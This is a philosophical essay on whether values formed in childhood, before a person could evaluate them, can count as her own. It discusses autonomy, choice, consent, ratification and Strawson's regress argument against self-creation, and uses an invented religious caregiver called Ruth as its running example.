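# Whether values formed before we could judge them can be our own

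## Formative commitments and what it means to own one

A formative commitment is a value, loyalty or love that a person acquired before she could evaluate it, and that then shapes how she evaluates other things. Most people have several, such as devotion to a parent, a religion, or an idea of what counts as honest work. Philosophers discuss these commitments mainly in connection with autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own values.

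In *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, the philosopher David Copp (2007) sets out the difficulty that formative commitments raise. A person governs herself only if she governs her life in accord with her values, but except in unusual cases, she did not choose those values. Her family, friends and culture shaped them, and she had no control over the process. Her values may then seem to be her own only "in the trivial sense that she is the person who has them", and a life lived by them may not seem self-governed at all.

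The same influences also make it possible to have values at all. Copp doubts that someone who grew up outside any society, with no shared norms and no examples of how to live, would have anything we could properly call a value. She would spend her days meeting her needs. Taking the influence away would therefore not leave her with values that were more her own. Copp's solution is that socialising a child creates an agent capable of autonomy where none existed before. He also separates the puzzle from the problem of free will. If causal determinism ruled out self-government, it would do so for values adopted after long thought in adulthood as much as for those absorbed in early childhood.

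### What a commitment is

In *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Schaab (2019) distinguishes three uses of the word "commitment". Believing that p, and that p implies q, commits a person to believing q. A promise commits her to the person who received it. She can also be committed in the sense of being dedicated, as people are to a career or to a sick brother. Formative commitments are of this last kind. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) calls them "internal" because nobody else has to accept them or even know of them. Her example is committing to Brad Pitt while alone in one's living room.

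A commitment lasts longer than a passing desire and does more to settle what a person will do. In *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, Alonso (2024) writes that a desire "settles nothing". Someone may want to see a film tonight, and keep wanting to, yet reasonably stay in with a novel. Even an intention gives way easily if no reason supports it. Alonso imagines a person doodling in a coffee shop for no reason, who stops as soon as a pleasant neighbour walks in. A commitment tends to persist when reasons to do something else turn up, and Alonso attributes this to the person regarding certain considerations as good reasons for what she is doing. A commitment can also survive the loss of desire. Chang gives the example of a middle-aged man who has no wish to exercise but remains committed to his morning calisthenics.

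Committing to something is also different from believing that it is valuable. Chang asks the reader to picture two people in the same situation, each deciding whether to commit to a partner. One commits and the other does not, and neither need be irrational. If committing were simply believing that the relationship had special value, the two would hold different beliefs on identical evidence, and it is hard to see how both could be reasonable. Zhang gives a plainer case in *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*, describing a music lover who has been to death metal concerts and judges the music to be good, but concludes that it is just not for her.

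Philosophers disagree more about whether a person can value something without believing it good. Samuel Scheffler lists four conditions for valuing a thing for its own sake: believing it good, being susceptible to various emotions about it, experiencing those emotions as appropriate, and treating considerations about it as reasons for action. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, argues that the last three are enough, using the example of Rafael, who considers professional sport worthless but gets caught up in a football tournament in Munich. He follows the matches, is crushed when Germany loses, feels no shame about it, and still says, when asked, that football is not a worthy pursuit. *The Conditions and Possibility of Commitment* argues instead that commitment cannot function without beliefs about value, and that these must present the value as independent of the person who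 holds them. If that is right, a person who stops believing in the worth of a practice may still be attached to it, but she is no longer committed to it.

Commitments also differ from habits. Chang observes that a person from a long line of lawyers may drift into the law, which is different from being committed to it, even if the committed lawyer never decided on the career either. Copp's account of values helps explain the difference. On his view, to value friendship a person must have the concept of friendship, keep up a stable policy of pursuing friendships, and think better or worse of herself depending on how well she does this. Habits usually lack this last feature. Someone who always takes the same seat on the bus may be annoyed to find it occupied, but she does not think less of herself for sitting elsewhere.

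A commitment is a lasting dedication to a person, practice or ideal. The committed person treats it as a source of reasons and partly measures herself by it. This definition is broader than Chang's. She holds that committing means willing something to be a reason for oneself, but a small child's loyalty to her family may not involve such an act of will.

### "Before she could evaluate it"

The phrase covers three situations. In the first, the person lacks the capacity to judge values. Copp points out that a young child does not understand what is happening as she takes on the values around her, and that she can neither prevent it nor decide to allow it, at least in the earliest stages. The capacity presumably develops one part at a time. A ten-year-old may quickly notice that a rule favours her brother but still be unable to ask whether obedience is worth much.

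A person may also be able to evaluate her values but know of no alternatives to compare them with. Copp draws here on the political philosopher Will Kymlicka, who argues that a culture gives its members options to choose from and makes those options meaningful to them. He quotes Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz, who write that "familiarity with a culture determines the boundaries of the imaginable". Kymlicka thinks people can still stand back and assess their culture's values. But an intelligent adult in a closed community may reason well about the ways of life she has seen without ever considering others.

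Finally, she may have the capacity and the alternatives but never have had occasion to use them. Alonso's example is Tom, a first-year student who plans to go to law school. After doing worse than he expected in two courses, he wonders why and realises that he has never thought seriously about the plan. It came from an unconscious desire to please his parents. Nothing had stopped him from examining it earlier. This matters for the puzzle because it is easier to say that Tom could have examined his plan than that a child could have.

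A person can hold the same commitment through all three situations. For example, a girl adopts it at four, before she can judge it. At fourteen she knows of no alternative to compare it with, and at thirty she is too busy living by it to question it.

### Four senses of "my own"

In the weakest sense, a value belongs to a person because she has it, as a headache does, or a tune she cannot get out of her head. Owning a value requires a stronger relation to it than merely having it, and philosophers have had at least three such relations in mind.

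In one sense, a person owns a value if it is attributable to her, meaning that others can credit it to her, so that it shows what she is like and gives them grounds to admire or criticise her. This may take little self-knowledge. Copp mentions Michael Smith's example of a man who always goes home by the longer of two routes and explains that it passes a newsagent where he can buy a foreign paper. Without knowing it, he goes that way to see his reflection in the mirrors and windows. It seems fair to call him vain. Yet Copp denies that acting on a motive hidden from oneself is self-government in the full sense, so a trait can be attributable to someone who does not govern herself by it. It is less clear whether a motive is attributable to someone who knows about it and rejects it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), many theories rest on the intuition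 that an action is not attributable to the agent, in the way self-government requires, if she repudiates it even as she performs it.

In the sense connected with autonomy, a value is a person's own if she governs herself in living by it. Copp compares her to a state. A country whose laws swing between extremes with each temporary coalition governs itself only in a weak sense. Full self-government requires both lasting concerns that give decisions a direction and the ability to revise those concerns. A person can have this ability without using it, and theories of autonomy disagree about how much she must actually have reconsidered.

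Authenticity is being true to oneself in how one lives, though theories differ on what that self is. A value is a person's own in this sense if it expresses who she is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* traces the contrast between authenticity and autonomy to the reaction against Kant. For Kant, the autonomous will gives itself laws that any rational being could accept, and it excludes feelings, habits and everything else particular to the individual. The Romantics prized these particulars and wanted a person to be her own person, not only to think for herself. A daughter's tenderness towards her father, for example, would matter a great deal to Romantic authenticity but contribute nothing to Kantian autonomy.

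Zhang describes a kind of valuing that partly makes someone the person she is, but adds that she may still lack authenticity if the values are not her own. Her values are suspect if she acquired them in a way that prevented her from developing or using the ability to evaluate them.

### The structural and the historical view

The structural view, which Alfred Mele calls internalism, is that ownership depends only on how a person's attitudes fit together now. Harry Frankfurt, its best-known defender, argues that it does not matter what caused a desire as long as the person identifies with it, meaning that she accepts it as expressing what she really wants.

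On the historical view, which Mele calls externalism, whether a person owns her attitudes depends partly on how she acquired them. John Christman and Mele both defend versions of this view. On Christman's version, a desire acquired through brainwashing is not autonomous, however well it fits with the rest of the person's mind.

### An invented example: Ruth

Ruth, an invented character, was raised from birth in a strict religious community that cares for its old at home until they die. She carried their trays as a small child and sat up with the dying at fifteen. At forty she is devoted to the work. She treats an old neighbour's loneliness as a reason to change her plans, and she thinks badly of herself when she has been short with someone in her care. There are four versions of Ruth, which differ in what she thinks of this devotion. The last also differs in how she acquired it.

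In variant A Ruth has never examined it, and nobody has asked her to justify it. Tom had not examined his plan either, and on Alonso's account he was not committed to law school at all. But Ruth is not quite in Tom's position, because he was unaware of the wish that moved him and so could not treat it as a reason. Ruth can say at once that she gets up at three in the morning because the old man is frightened. She has never considered whether a life built around such reasons is a good one, or good for her.

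In variant B she has examined her devotion and keeps it gladly. She has seen families who pay strangers to look after their parents and has talked to people who left the community, and she would not exchange her life for theirs. But she judged those lives by standards that came partly from her upbringing. The same is true of anyone who examines a formative commitment, so examining it does not quickly settle whether it is one's own.

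Variant C reverses Ruth's opinion of the practice. She now thinks it uses up the lives of the women who carry it out, and she disapproves of it and of her own part in it. But she cannot stop caring. When the bell rings at night she is out of bed before she has thought about it, and if she stays away she is miserable with worry. Her case is harder than Rafael's because he merely fails to find football valuable, whereas she believes the practice does harm. He also regards his feelings as appropriate, while she may well regard hers as a mistake she keeps making. If so, she would not meet even Kubala's reduced list of conditions for valuing the work, though her behaviour would still show that she is devoted to it.

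Variant D is much like B. Ruth has thought about her devotion, knows the alternatives and is glad to have it. But she does not know that the elders deliberately instilled it by telling the children stories the elders knew to be false. If she learned of this deceit, she would recoil. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar difficulty for Christman's theory: a person may endorse a desire without endorsing the means by which others forced her to develop it. Variant D differs from B in two ways that are easy to confuse. The deceit is in Ruth's past, but her readiness to recoil is part of her present state of mind, even though nothing has yet brought it out. A defender of the structural view can therefore take account of that readiness without looking into her history.

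## Choice: in what sense a commitment formed in childhood could count as chosen

Copp's puzzle starts from the claim that people mostly do not choose their values. This is clearly true of Ruth if choosing means picking among several options, since she was carrying trays to old people before she could judge such things. But people also say that someone chose her life because she agreed to it, stayed when she could have left, or came to embrace it years later. In these looser senses, a commitment formed in childhood has a better chance of counting as chosen.

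### Selecting among alternatives

In the ordinary sense, a person chooses when she knows of at least two options, is able to take either, and settles on one because of something she sees in it. It is harder to say how much she must know about them. In *The Philosophy of Loyalty* (1908), the American philosopher Josiah Royce describes a young woman at the start of a promising career whose family suddenly needs her at home to bring up the younger children. She cannot find out which life would do more good. Royce advises her to decide anyway, "knowingly if you can, ignorantly if you must", and compares the decision to a marriage, which people also enter without knowing the consequences. She is still making a choice despite her ignorance of the consequences, but she would not be if she had never heard of women having careers.

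A small child meets none of these conditions. At four, Ruth did not know that some families pay strangers to look after their parents, could not have gone to live with such a family, and had no standard for preferring either arrangement. Royce thinks everyone begins like this, learning what to live for from parents, teachers, playmates, custom or a church. The same conclusion follows from the definition of a formative commitment, because anyone who selected a value for reasons would already have evaluated it.

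An adult can later choose whether to keep a commitment she formed in childhood, but by then she already has it. Her upbringing has also supplied some of the standards she uses to decide.

A person can select something without being very committed to it. In *Autonomy and Authenticity as Ideals of Agency*, White (2015) describes a medical student called Dutiful David, who comes from a family of doctors and has never loved medicine. His father wants him to be a surgeon, his mother wants him to follow her into oncology, and he has arranged his studies to avoid disappointing them. David knew of other careers and had a reason for taking this one, so by the ordinary standard he chose medicine. But he is hardly committed to it, unlike Ruth, who is committed to work she never selected.

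Rejecting one's upbringing is no better a sign of choice. White points out that people who abandon an inherited way of life often adopt another ready-made one that is no more their own. His example is Hipster Harry, who follows some of the same magazines as his conformist sister to make sure he likes nothing in them. Her tastes therefore determine what he wears almost as much as what she wears.

### Consenting to what is already there

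Royce defines loyalty as "the willing and practical and thoroughgoing devotion of a person to a cause". He takes a cause to be something larger than the person that ties her to other people, such as a country, a church or a family. His first examples of loyalty are patriots, martyrs and the captain who is last to leave the sinking ship. Devotion to a cause is willing, in his sense, when the loyal man "chooses it, or, at all events, approves it", so a person can be willingly devoted to a cause that she approves of but never selected.

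Royce has to allow this because he finds a difficulty in everyone's moral life. A person can learn only from her own will why a plan of life is right for her, but if she looks inside herself, apart from any training, she finds conflicting impulses and no plan. She gets her plans by imitating other people. That training also makes her want her own way, so she swings between conforming and rebelling. Royce thinks loyalty ends this conflict, because the loyal person finds a cause in the social world and makes serving it her own aim.

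He applies this to the family, a cause people are born into. Family ties, so far as they are natural, are opportunities for loyalty, he writes, and they become instances of choosing a loyalty when a person has "deliberately chosen or recognized" them. A woman is therefore not loyal merely because she is somebody's daughter, and no convention can settle her loyalty without her consent. She can choose this loyalty without having picked her parents, by recognising the tie as hers to serve.

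Royce thinks this recognition comes fairly late. Affection, obedience and growing patience prepare a child for loyalty, but he thinks its "true and systematic" form can hardly come before adolescence. He sees simple versions earlier, in a gang of boys or among schoolchildren who refuse to tell tales to the teacher. On this account, Ruth's attachment at four was at most the beginning of a loyalty, and she could not have fully consented to it until her teens.

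Consent normally makes a difference to what happens. A patient does not devise her operation, but she can stop it by refusing. Refusing a formative commitment may have no such effect, since in variant C Ruth disapproves of her devotion and goes on caring all the same. If her answer changes nothing, it seems doubtful that it could count as consent. Royce's account suggests a reply, because it separates a cause's attraction from the decision to serve it. A cause has to fascinate a person before she can be loyal to it, and she cannot produce the fascination at will. It then takes possession of her, "but not without my voluntary complicity". Royce compares this to the older theological idea that grace takes control of the sinner but saves him only if his will accepts it. On this view, a person can give or withhold permission for the attraction to direct what she does. Many people have this power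 over their early attachments, as when a man stops attending the church of his childhood even though he cannot stop missing it.

Even so, Royce moves too easily from approving of a commitment to choosing it. A woman whose parents emigrated when she was two may always be glad they did, but she did not choose to emigrate. Her approval of a commitment shows that she agrees with it now, but before we call it chosen, we should know whether she would have acted differently if she had disapproved.

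### Keeping it up when one could leave

Whatever happened to Ruth at four, she was free to leave at eighteen, and someone might say that she has chosen her life again every year since. This argument has some force because keeping a commitment takes continued effort, and Ruth still has to make herself get out of bed at three in the morning.

When an adult stays in the community that raised her, how strongly this suggests that she chose its values depends on what she would lose by leaving. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist group, live in colonies that own everything in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), members expelled from a colony for joining another church claimed a share of the property they had helped build up. The Supreme Court of Canada decided that they were entitled to nothing. Justice Pigeon dissented, arguing that religious freedom includes the freedom to change one's religion, and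 that such a rule makes leaving close to impossible. A middle-aged farmer who stays under this rule may do so because he is devout, or because he would have nowhere to live if he left.

We can separate the cases by imagining that only the commitment is gone. Suppose Ruth woke up tomorrow with no interest in caring for the old. If she would still be there a year later because she has no money, no trade and no relatives outside, then we can learn very little from her staying now. Losing her old neighbour's company is different, because it matters to her as a result of her devotion to him, and anyone who leaves what she loves will lose something of that sort. Obstacles to leaving make staying uninformative when they would keep a person there even if she no longer cared.

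What Ruth would lose by leaving makes it hard to know why she stays, but it does not prove that she stays to avoid the loss. John Locke imagined a man whom others carry, asleep, into a room with somebody he has longed to see. They lock the door, and he wakes up delighted and stays. Locke says that he stays willingly, although he is not free to go. Ruth could likewise be doing the work out of love, in a community that would have kept her there anyway. We would learn more about her reasons by asking her, or by seeing how she treats a difficult old man when nobody is checking, than from the fact that she has not left. Whether she chooses to stay also depends partly on what "choosing" means. She does if it means acting willingly on her own reasons, but not if it also requires being able to leave.

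A commitment can also itself keep a person from seriously considering leaving. In *The Philosophy of Loyalty*, Royce calls breaking a tie one has loyally accepted "moral suicide". He allows it only when keeping the tie would mean disloyalty to the "universal cause of loyalty", the flourishing of loyalty among people generally. Wanting one's freedom back is not a good enough reason. He describes loyal people as feeling that their cause forbids them to doubt it. Someone who sees her commitment this way will not regard leaving as one option among others. But leaving cannot have to be a serious possibility for keeping a commitment to count as choosing it, because then the most devoted members of a community would choose it least, and those most ready to leave would choose it most.

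One of Royce's own examples suggests a better condition, that the person knows what she is turning down. A friend of Royce's youth could have had a successful scholarly career if he had helped his chief deceive the public about a matter of fact. He refused without hesitating and lost the career. Royce calls this a choice, and most people would agree, although the friend was never seriously tempted to go along with the deception. He knew what he was turning down, since he had loved the career and could have said what was good about it. A person whose elders taught her that even wondering about life outside is a betrayal may be unable to say what she is refusing, because she has never let herself consider that life.

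Royce once gave a group of young people a lecture on loyalty, and a Russian immigrant's son objected that tyrants had always used loyalty as their main tool. Royce answered that the young man was himself loyal, to the cause of the oppressed. He was probably right, but his answer does not remove the danger that tyrants will exploit loyalty. Royce does let a person abandon a cause when she learns that it is unworthy, but a loyalty that discourages her from examining the cause makes her less likely to learn this. Staying is therefore good evidence of choice when a person can say what the alternative offers and would not have stayed because of penalties alone.

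### Ratifying it later

A person who examines her upbringing at thirty and approves of it might claim not only that she now chooses to continue the commitment, but that she has made the original commitment her choice. Courts allow something similar when an agent signs a contract without authority. If the person he signed for later ratifies it, they treat the contract as binding from the day the agent signed.

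But the law also sets a limit that fits childhood fairly closely. In *Kelner v. Baxter* (1866), the promoters of a hotel company bought wine on its behalf before it was formed. The company later tried to adopt the purchase, but the court held that a company could not ratify a contract made before it existed, so the promoters had to pay for the wine themselves. The company could have made a new contract, effective from then on. If Copp is right that upbringing creates the autonomous agent, there was nobody yet who could have authorised Ruth's devotion when she took it on, and her approval at thirty resembles the new contract.

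Later events can change what earlier ones were. A dinner can become the start of a marriage, although neither person could have known it at the time, and Ruth's first errands with the trays may likewise become the start of a life she chose. But this gives her less than she wanted, because the couple did not choose to marry at that dinner, and Ruth did not choose a vocation by carrying soup at four. Ratifying the commitment changes its standing only from then on. She can now defend it as her policy, and it would be odd for her to go on blaming it on her parents.

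### Choosing oneself as a whole

The existentialist Jean-Paul Sartre held that each person makes an original choice of who she is, and that her particular aims and feelings express it. His *Being and Nothingness* (1943) gives the example of a hiker who, after hours of walking, throws down his pack and gives in to tiredness while his companions go on. He could have kept walking, but he might have had to change his whole way of relating to his body and to effort, since that, and not exhaustion alone, led him to give in. People do not deliberate about the original choice, because it settles what will count as a reason when they deliberate.

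Sartre held that the facts about a person never determine what those facts mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authenticity* (2014) explains that he uses "facticity" for facts such as her past, her body and her social position. They limit what she can do, but she decides how they matter, and a situation looks threatening or inviting only in light of commitments she already has. Sartre applied this idea to children as well. In his study of Baudelaire (1947), the poet is seven when his widowed mother remarries. He feels cast out and makes what Sartre calls his original choice, which is to take up the solitude others have forced on him as something he wants for himself.

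If Sartre is right, a child can choose a formative commitment at the time she acquires it. His evidence is that the same events could have had a different meaning. Another girl in Ruth's position might have seen the trays as drudgery and grown up longing to get away. But two children can respond differently without either having chosen her response, since they may differ in temperament. Choice in Sartre's sense also involves no deliberation or comparison of options, and it is hard to distinguish from coming to see things in a certain way.

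Charles Taylor made a deeper objection in "Responsibility for Self" (1976), where, as Meijer (2018) notes in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, the term "strong evaluation" first appears. A strong evaluator judges her desires by their worth, for instance as noble or petty, while someone who merely weighs them asks which she wants more. Taylor takes up Sartre's story of a young man in occupied France who must either stay with his mother or leave to join the fight. The young man is torn because both claims already bind him. If his choice gave them their force, he could escape the dilemma by deciding that one no longer counted.

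Taylor draws a general argument from this. Someone who chooses her values by relying on values she already has is not choosing from the ground up. If she sets them all aside, she has no basis for judging one option better than another, and can only find herself leaning one way. Sartre could fairly reply that no value settled what the young man should do, and that he had to decide regardless. Taylor can accept that people have to choose between conflicting values without a rule, and still hold that they could not choose all their values at once. His argument implies that a woman who put aside everything her parents taught her, and had nothing else to go on, would be in no position to choose well.

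Søren Kierkegaard's idea of choosing oneself is less vulnerable to this objection, because the self a person chooses is one she has received. In Kierkegaard's *Either/Or* (1843), a married judge writes letters to a young friend who drifts from one enjoyment to the next. The judge wants him to choose himself, and writes, "I do not create myself, I choose myself." The chosen self must already exist, or there would be nothing to choose. In another sense it comes into existence with the choice, because until then the young man has merely been whatever he happened to be. The judge compares him to an heir who does not possess his fortune until he comes of age.

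The chosen self has a history, some of it painful, and ties to a family and to the human race. The judge says that a person cannot give up any of this. A person must even repent of his father's wrongs, and the judge expects that his own small son will one day repent of the judge's. Choosing oneself therefore means answering for all of one's upbringing, not keeping only the good parts. In an extract in the University of Copenhagen's *Either/Or. Part Two*, the judge says that a man has chosen himself ethically only when awareness of responsibility for himself accompanies his every movement. *A Dialogue Between Worldviews "Either/Or"*, from the same university's Kierkegaard centre, says that a person must "appropriate, choose, or receive" himself. "Receive" is perhaps the most accurate of these words for values acquired in childhood.

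Taylor's objection still partly applies here. The judge says that the choice he urges comes before any choice between good and evil, and consists in "choosing to will". If the young man asks why he should make this choice, any reason the judge gives must depend on something the young man already cares about. The judge constantly appeals to such things, including the young man's unhappiness and his fear of wasting his life. He is persuading someone who already has values to take them seriously, which is a more modest and more believable project than the one his language suggests.

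According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin Heidegger holds that we find ourselves "thrown" into a situation we did not make, with moods and commitments already in place, and that our ways of being a teacher or a parent come ready-made from the people around us. On his view, a person can still commit herself resolutely to one of these lives and take responsibility for what she does in it. Some of his readers distinguish between owning one's life, disowning it, and the ordinary condition of having done neither.

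### Ruth A and Ruth B

Ruth in variant A, who has never examined her devotion, is in that ordinary condition. She didn't select it and hasn't ratified it since. She has stayed, but she never thought of leaving and could not say what another life would offer her. Royce might still call her loyal, since he insists that the humblest people can be, and she clearly serves willingly. If willing service is enough for consent, she consents, but saying that she has chosen would stretch the word.

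Ruth in variant B has made a real choice, since she has compared her life with others and prefers it, but it was a choice to continue. How much her staying adds depends on facts the example leaves open, such as whether her sisters would speak to her again if she left. Kierkegaard's judge would ask her not only to be glad but also to answer for whatever was wrong in the practice she inherited, including what it took from the women who nursed before her.

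Neither Ruth chose to acquire the devotion. Only Sartre's account counts acquiring a value in childhood as a choice, and it does so by leaving out most of what "choice" ordinarily means. Consenting to a formative commitment, staying with it and taking over one's past can make it chosen from some later point, and in variant B they have probably made Ruth's devotion chosen.

The devotion could still have been Ruth's own before then. Concluding that it wasn't requires the further premise that people own only the values they have chosen. Dutiful David chose medicine, but his career is probably no more his own than Ruth's work is hers. The premise may also require something impossible, since a person would already need some values to choose her first ones.

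## Self-creation: the regress that faces any demand for choice

In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, the British philosopher Galen Strawson (1994) turns the difficulty of choosing one's first values into an argument that applies to everyone, whatever their childhood. His argument is about responsibility for actions, so applying it to the ownership of values requires one further premise.

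### Strawson's argument

Strawson is concerned with "ultimate" responsibility, by which he means the kind that would at least make sense of the idea that someone could justly go to heaven or hell for what she did. A person can believe she has it without believing in either place. Strawson imagines someone outside a shop with her last ten-pound note, deciding between a cake and an Oxfam collecting tin. She will probably feel that what she does next is up to her in just this absolute way. His argument that she is mistaken runs roughly as follows:

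1. When a person acts for a reason, she does what she does because of how she is mentally, which includes her values.
2. To be ultimately responsible for the action, she must therefore be ultimately responsible for how she is, at least in certain crucial mental respects.
3. To be ultimately responsible for how she is, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in making herself so.
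4. She could make such a choice only in the light of values she already had.
5. She must then be ultimately responsible for those earlier values too, and so must have chosen them in the light of still earlier ones.
6. The same is true of every earlier set of values, so the series of choices could never have started.
7. Nobody, therefore, is ultimately responsible for what she does.

In variant B, Ruth has compared her life with others and keeps it. Suppose she does so partly because she finds ingratitude ugly, and that she chose this standard too, at nineteen, after seeing a family neglect a dying man. To be moved by that, she must already have cared about the dying. If we ask how she came to care, we soon reach a child of four with a tray, and not long before that there was nobody who could choose.

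Strawson also gives a version without the regress. Heredity and early experience make a person what she is at first, and she is not responsible for either. She may later try to change herself, but what she tries to change, how she goes about it and how far she succeeds all depend on what heredity and experience have already made of her. Strawson does not assume determinism, so chance may also play a part, but she is no more responsible for a random event in her brain than for her genes.

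Neither version depends on a strict upbringing. A woman's parents might have taken her to a mosque, a synagogue and a humanist meeting and told her to make up her own mind, but she would not have chosen to be someone who does that. John Stuart Mill's father gave him an extreme form of this education, and Abdullayeva (2020), in *Educating for Autonomy*, points out that Mill came to feel that the habit of rational reflection was itself alien to him. If Ruth's devotion is not her own because she never chose it, then the other woman's open mind is not her own either.

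The further premise is that a value is fully a person's own only if she is ultimately responsible for having it. If that is true, and Strawson is right that nobody is ultimately responsible for how she is, then no value is fully anyone's own.

### Accepting the conclusion or rejecting the demand

A sceptic about ownership accepts this result. She can point out that people who think about responsibility often demand self-creation unprompted. Kant wrote of "man's character, which he himself creates", and John Patten, a British education minister, thought it self-evident that each person chooses while growing up whether to be good or bad. Strawson reports that his argument convinces almost all the students he has discussed it with, and that only two rejected it in fifteen years. This is weak evidence, because the students heard the argument from a teacher who believes it.

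The allowances people already make support the sceptic better. When we learn that a cruel man's father beat him every day, we tend to blame the man a little less, because he did not choose his starting point. Gentle people did not choose theirs either, so if an unchosen start counts against the cruel man's full ownership of his values, it is hard to see why it should not count against theirs.

In a later essay, *The Bounds of Freedom*, Strawson grants that adults can be fully responsible for their actions in an important sense, the one used by compatibilists, who think that people can be responsible even if determinism is true. He denies only that this is ultimate responsibility. A sceptic about ownership can likewise agree that Ruth's devotion is hers in a way that a hypnotist's command would not be, while insisting that it is not ultimately hers.

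Her opponent reasons in the other direction. If owning any value required choosing one's first values, nobody could own a value, so ownership cannot require that. This argument relies on the demand being impossible to meet. Cushing (2017), in *Self made*, quotes the American philosopher Susan Wolf as saying that "literal self-creation is not just empirically, but logically, impossible." A person would already have to exist to create themselves. More freedom or wiser parents would not have helped, so it seems odd to say Ruth missed out on something. A test that everybody fails also cannot distinguish Ruth in variant B, who is glad of her devotion, from Ruth in variant C, who wishes she could get rid of it.

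But the impossibility of self-creation does not by itself prove the opponent's case. Nobody has ever had magical powers, and we conclude from this that there are no witches, not that witches can do without magic. Strawson similarly points out that we have to understand the definition of a round square to see that there could not be one. The opponent needs an independent reason to think that people can own their values, or be responsible for their actions, without having made themselves.

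Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, proposes that sanity can give us the responsibility that seemed to require self-creation. By sanity she means the ability to know what the world is like and to tell right from wrong. A sane person has not created herself, but she can notice what is wrong with herself and try to correct it.

Alfred Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, uses ordinary children to test a principle he calls G: if a person is not morally responsible for any part or feature of the inner condition that produced her action, she is not morally responsible for the action. G is nearly Strawson's second premise without the word "ultimate". A newborn is responsible for nothing. If she grows into a child who is responsible for some of what she does, there must be an earliest such action, perhaps helping a playmate find his shoes, even if the boundary is blurred.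 She cannot be responsible for the kindness that led her to help, because she could have become responsible for it only through earlier responsible actions, and there were none. So if ordinary children ever become responsible for anything, G is false.

Strawson can reply that they never do, in his sense of the word, and Mele's argument cannot refute him because it is conditional. But it does make G hard to accept, because anyone who holds G about responsibility in the everyday sense has to say that no adult has ever deserved even the mildest thanks.

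Mele suggests that a weaker principle, G*, might be true. Under G*, a person who has no responsibility for any part of the inner condition behind her action lacks full-blown responsibility for the action. This fits the child with the shoes, who deserves some credit, though less than an adult would. Mele quotes the philosopher Michael McKenna, who thinks that the values children start with are "dumb luck" but that children can still be "a teeny bit free and responsible" when they act on them.

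Responsibility could then build up. If a child is slightly responsible for helping, she may become slightly responsible for being helpful, and when she later acts out of helpfulness, G* no longer rules out full responsibility. Ownership might grow in the same way. Ruth could have owned her devotion a little at seven and much more at thirty, without ever having chosen it from nothing.

Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that common sense partly supports the demand for self-creation and partly contradicts it, and that this makes Strawson's argument unpersuasive. Strawson himself describes both tendencies. People feel answerable for their characters, but when they stand outside the shop they also feel that being fully aware of the choice is enough to make them responsible, however they came to be as they are. If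 opinion is divided in this way, self-creation is not part of what everyone means by responsibility in the way that magic is part of what everyone means by a witch, and this helps Strawson's opponents.

### Making oneself in part

Aristotle asks for less than self-creation in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (fourth century BC), where he says that we are in a way part-causes of our own states of character. People become just by doing just things and careless by living carelessly, and he thinks only a senseless person could fail to know this. A man who has made himself ill by ignoring his doctors cannot get well by wishing, just as he cannot call back a stone he has thrown, but he could once have stayed healthy.

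Aristotle also considers an objection close to Strawson's. Each of us aims at what seems good to him, and what seems good depends on what sort of person he is, so perhaps people need to be born with good moral eyesight. He answers that virtue would then be no more voluntary than vice. He adds that even if nature does fix a person's ends, the person still does the rest himself.

This suits adults better than children. The sick man had heard his doctors' advice, but a child starts practising before she knows what the practice is for, and other people choose what she practises. Aristotle says that the habits we form from our earliest youth make all the difference, and he wants students of his ethics to have had a good upbringing already. Ruth helped to cause her own patience by carrying trays for years, but whoever gave her that task also helped to cause it.

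The American philosopher Robert Kane accepts that people must be responsible for their characters to be ultimately responsible for their actions, and he thinks they can be, provided that determinism is false. In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), he describes a businesswoman who sees someone being attacked in an alley while she is hurrying to an important meeting. She is torn between stopping, out of conscience, and going on, out of ambition. Kane holds that she is trying to do both at once, and that nothing, including her character, determines which effort will succeed. Whichever does, she will have succeeded in something she was trying to do. Kane calls such decisions self-forming actions. Because they shape her character, she can also be responsible for later actions that follow from it without a struggle.

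Strawson objects that if the efforts of Kane's businesswoman improve her character, and their outcome is partly a matter of chance, she seems merely lucky. Kane replies with the example of a man in a rage who brings his arm down on a glass table. It is undetermined whether the glass will break, but if it does, he can hardly say that chance broke it. This does not explain why the businesswoman was trying both to follow her conscience and to pursue her ambition, since she already had both motives when she entered the alley. She might trace each of them to earlier struggles, but those struggles also needed motives, and her first one must have been between motives she had not formed. Cushing concludes that what Kane defends falls short of self-creation. Strawson also argues that if responsibility depends on determinism being false, we can never know whether anyone is responsible for anything.

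Another suggestion, which Strawson associates with the philosopher C. A. Campbell, is that the self is separate from the character. A person's character inclines her toward certain choices, but her self decides. She could then be responsible for her choice without having made her character. Strawson replies that unless this separate self decides at random, its decisions must depend on what it is like, and it did not make itself either.

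### A self that grows from an unchosen core

In *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation*, Noggle (2005) rejects, according to Abdullayeva, the "ab initio requirement" that an attitude can be authentic, or a person's own, only if it comes from another authentic attitude. Under that requirement, a person's first attitudes would have to make themselves authentic. That would take a self that already existed, so that it could do the creating, but did not yet exist, so that it could be created.

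Noggle instead describes how a self gradually forms. The child starts as "a sort of chaotic psychological 'soup'". Over time, some of her beliefs and desires settle into a stable core, and she becomes able to reflect on them. Her peripheral attitudes change easily, as when she stops believing in Santa Claus. Her core attitudes rarely change, and when they do it is usually because they conflict, as when a believer cannot reconcile her faith with the suffering she sees. The new self is an authentic continuation of the old one if the change comes from within in this way, but not if it comes from a brain injury or a malicious surgeon.

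Noggle's hardest example is Edgar, the son of a crime boss. Edgar's father uses ordinary methods of child-rearing to encourage his violent impulses and discourage his compassion, and Edgar grows up thoroughly evil. Noggle thinks we should be outraged at what the father did to his son, but that Edgar's values, however bad, are authentically his, because there has never been another Edgar for his father to suppress.

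Abdullayeva agrees that nobody can create herself, but thinks Noggle is too quick to call the first self authentic. On her view, a person's initial attitudes are neither authentic nor inauthentic until that person can relate to them in some way. She argues that if someone's parents have instilled a desire so firmly that resisting it is not a real option, merely having had the desire from the start does not make that person autonomous.

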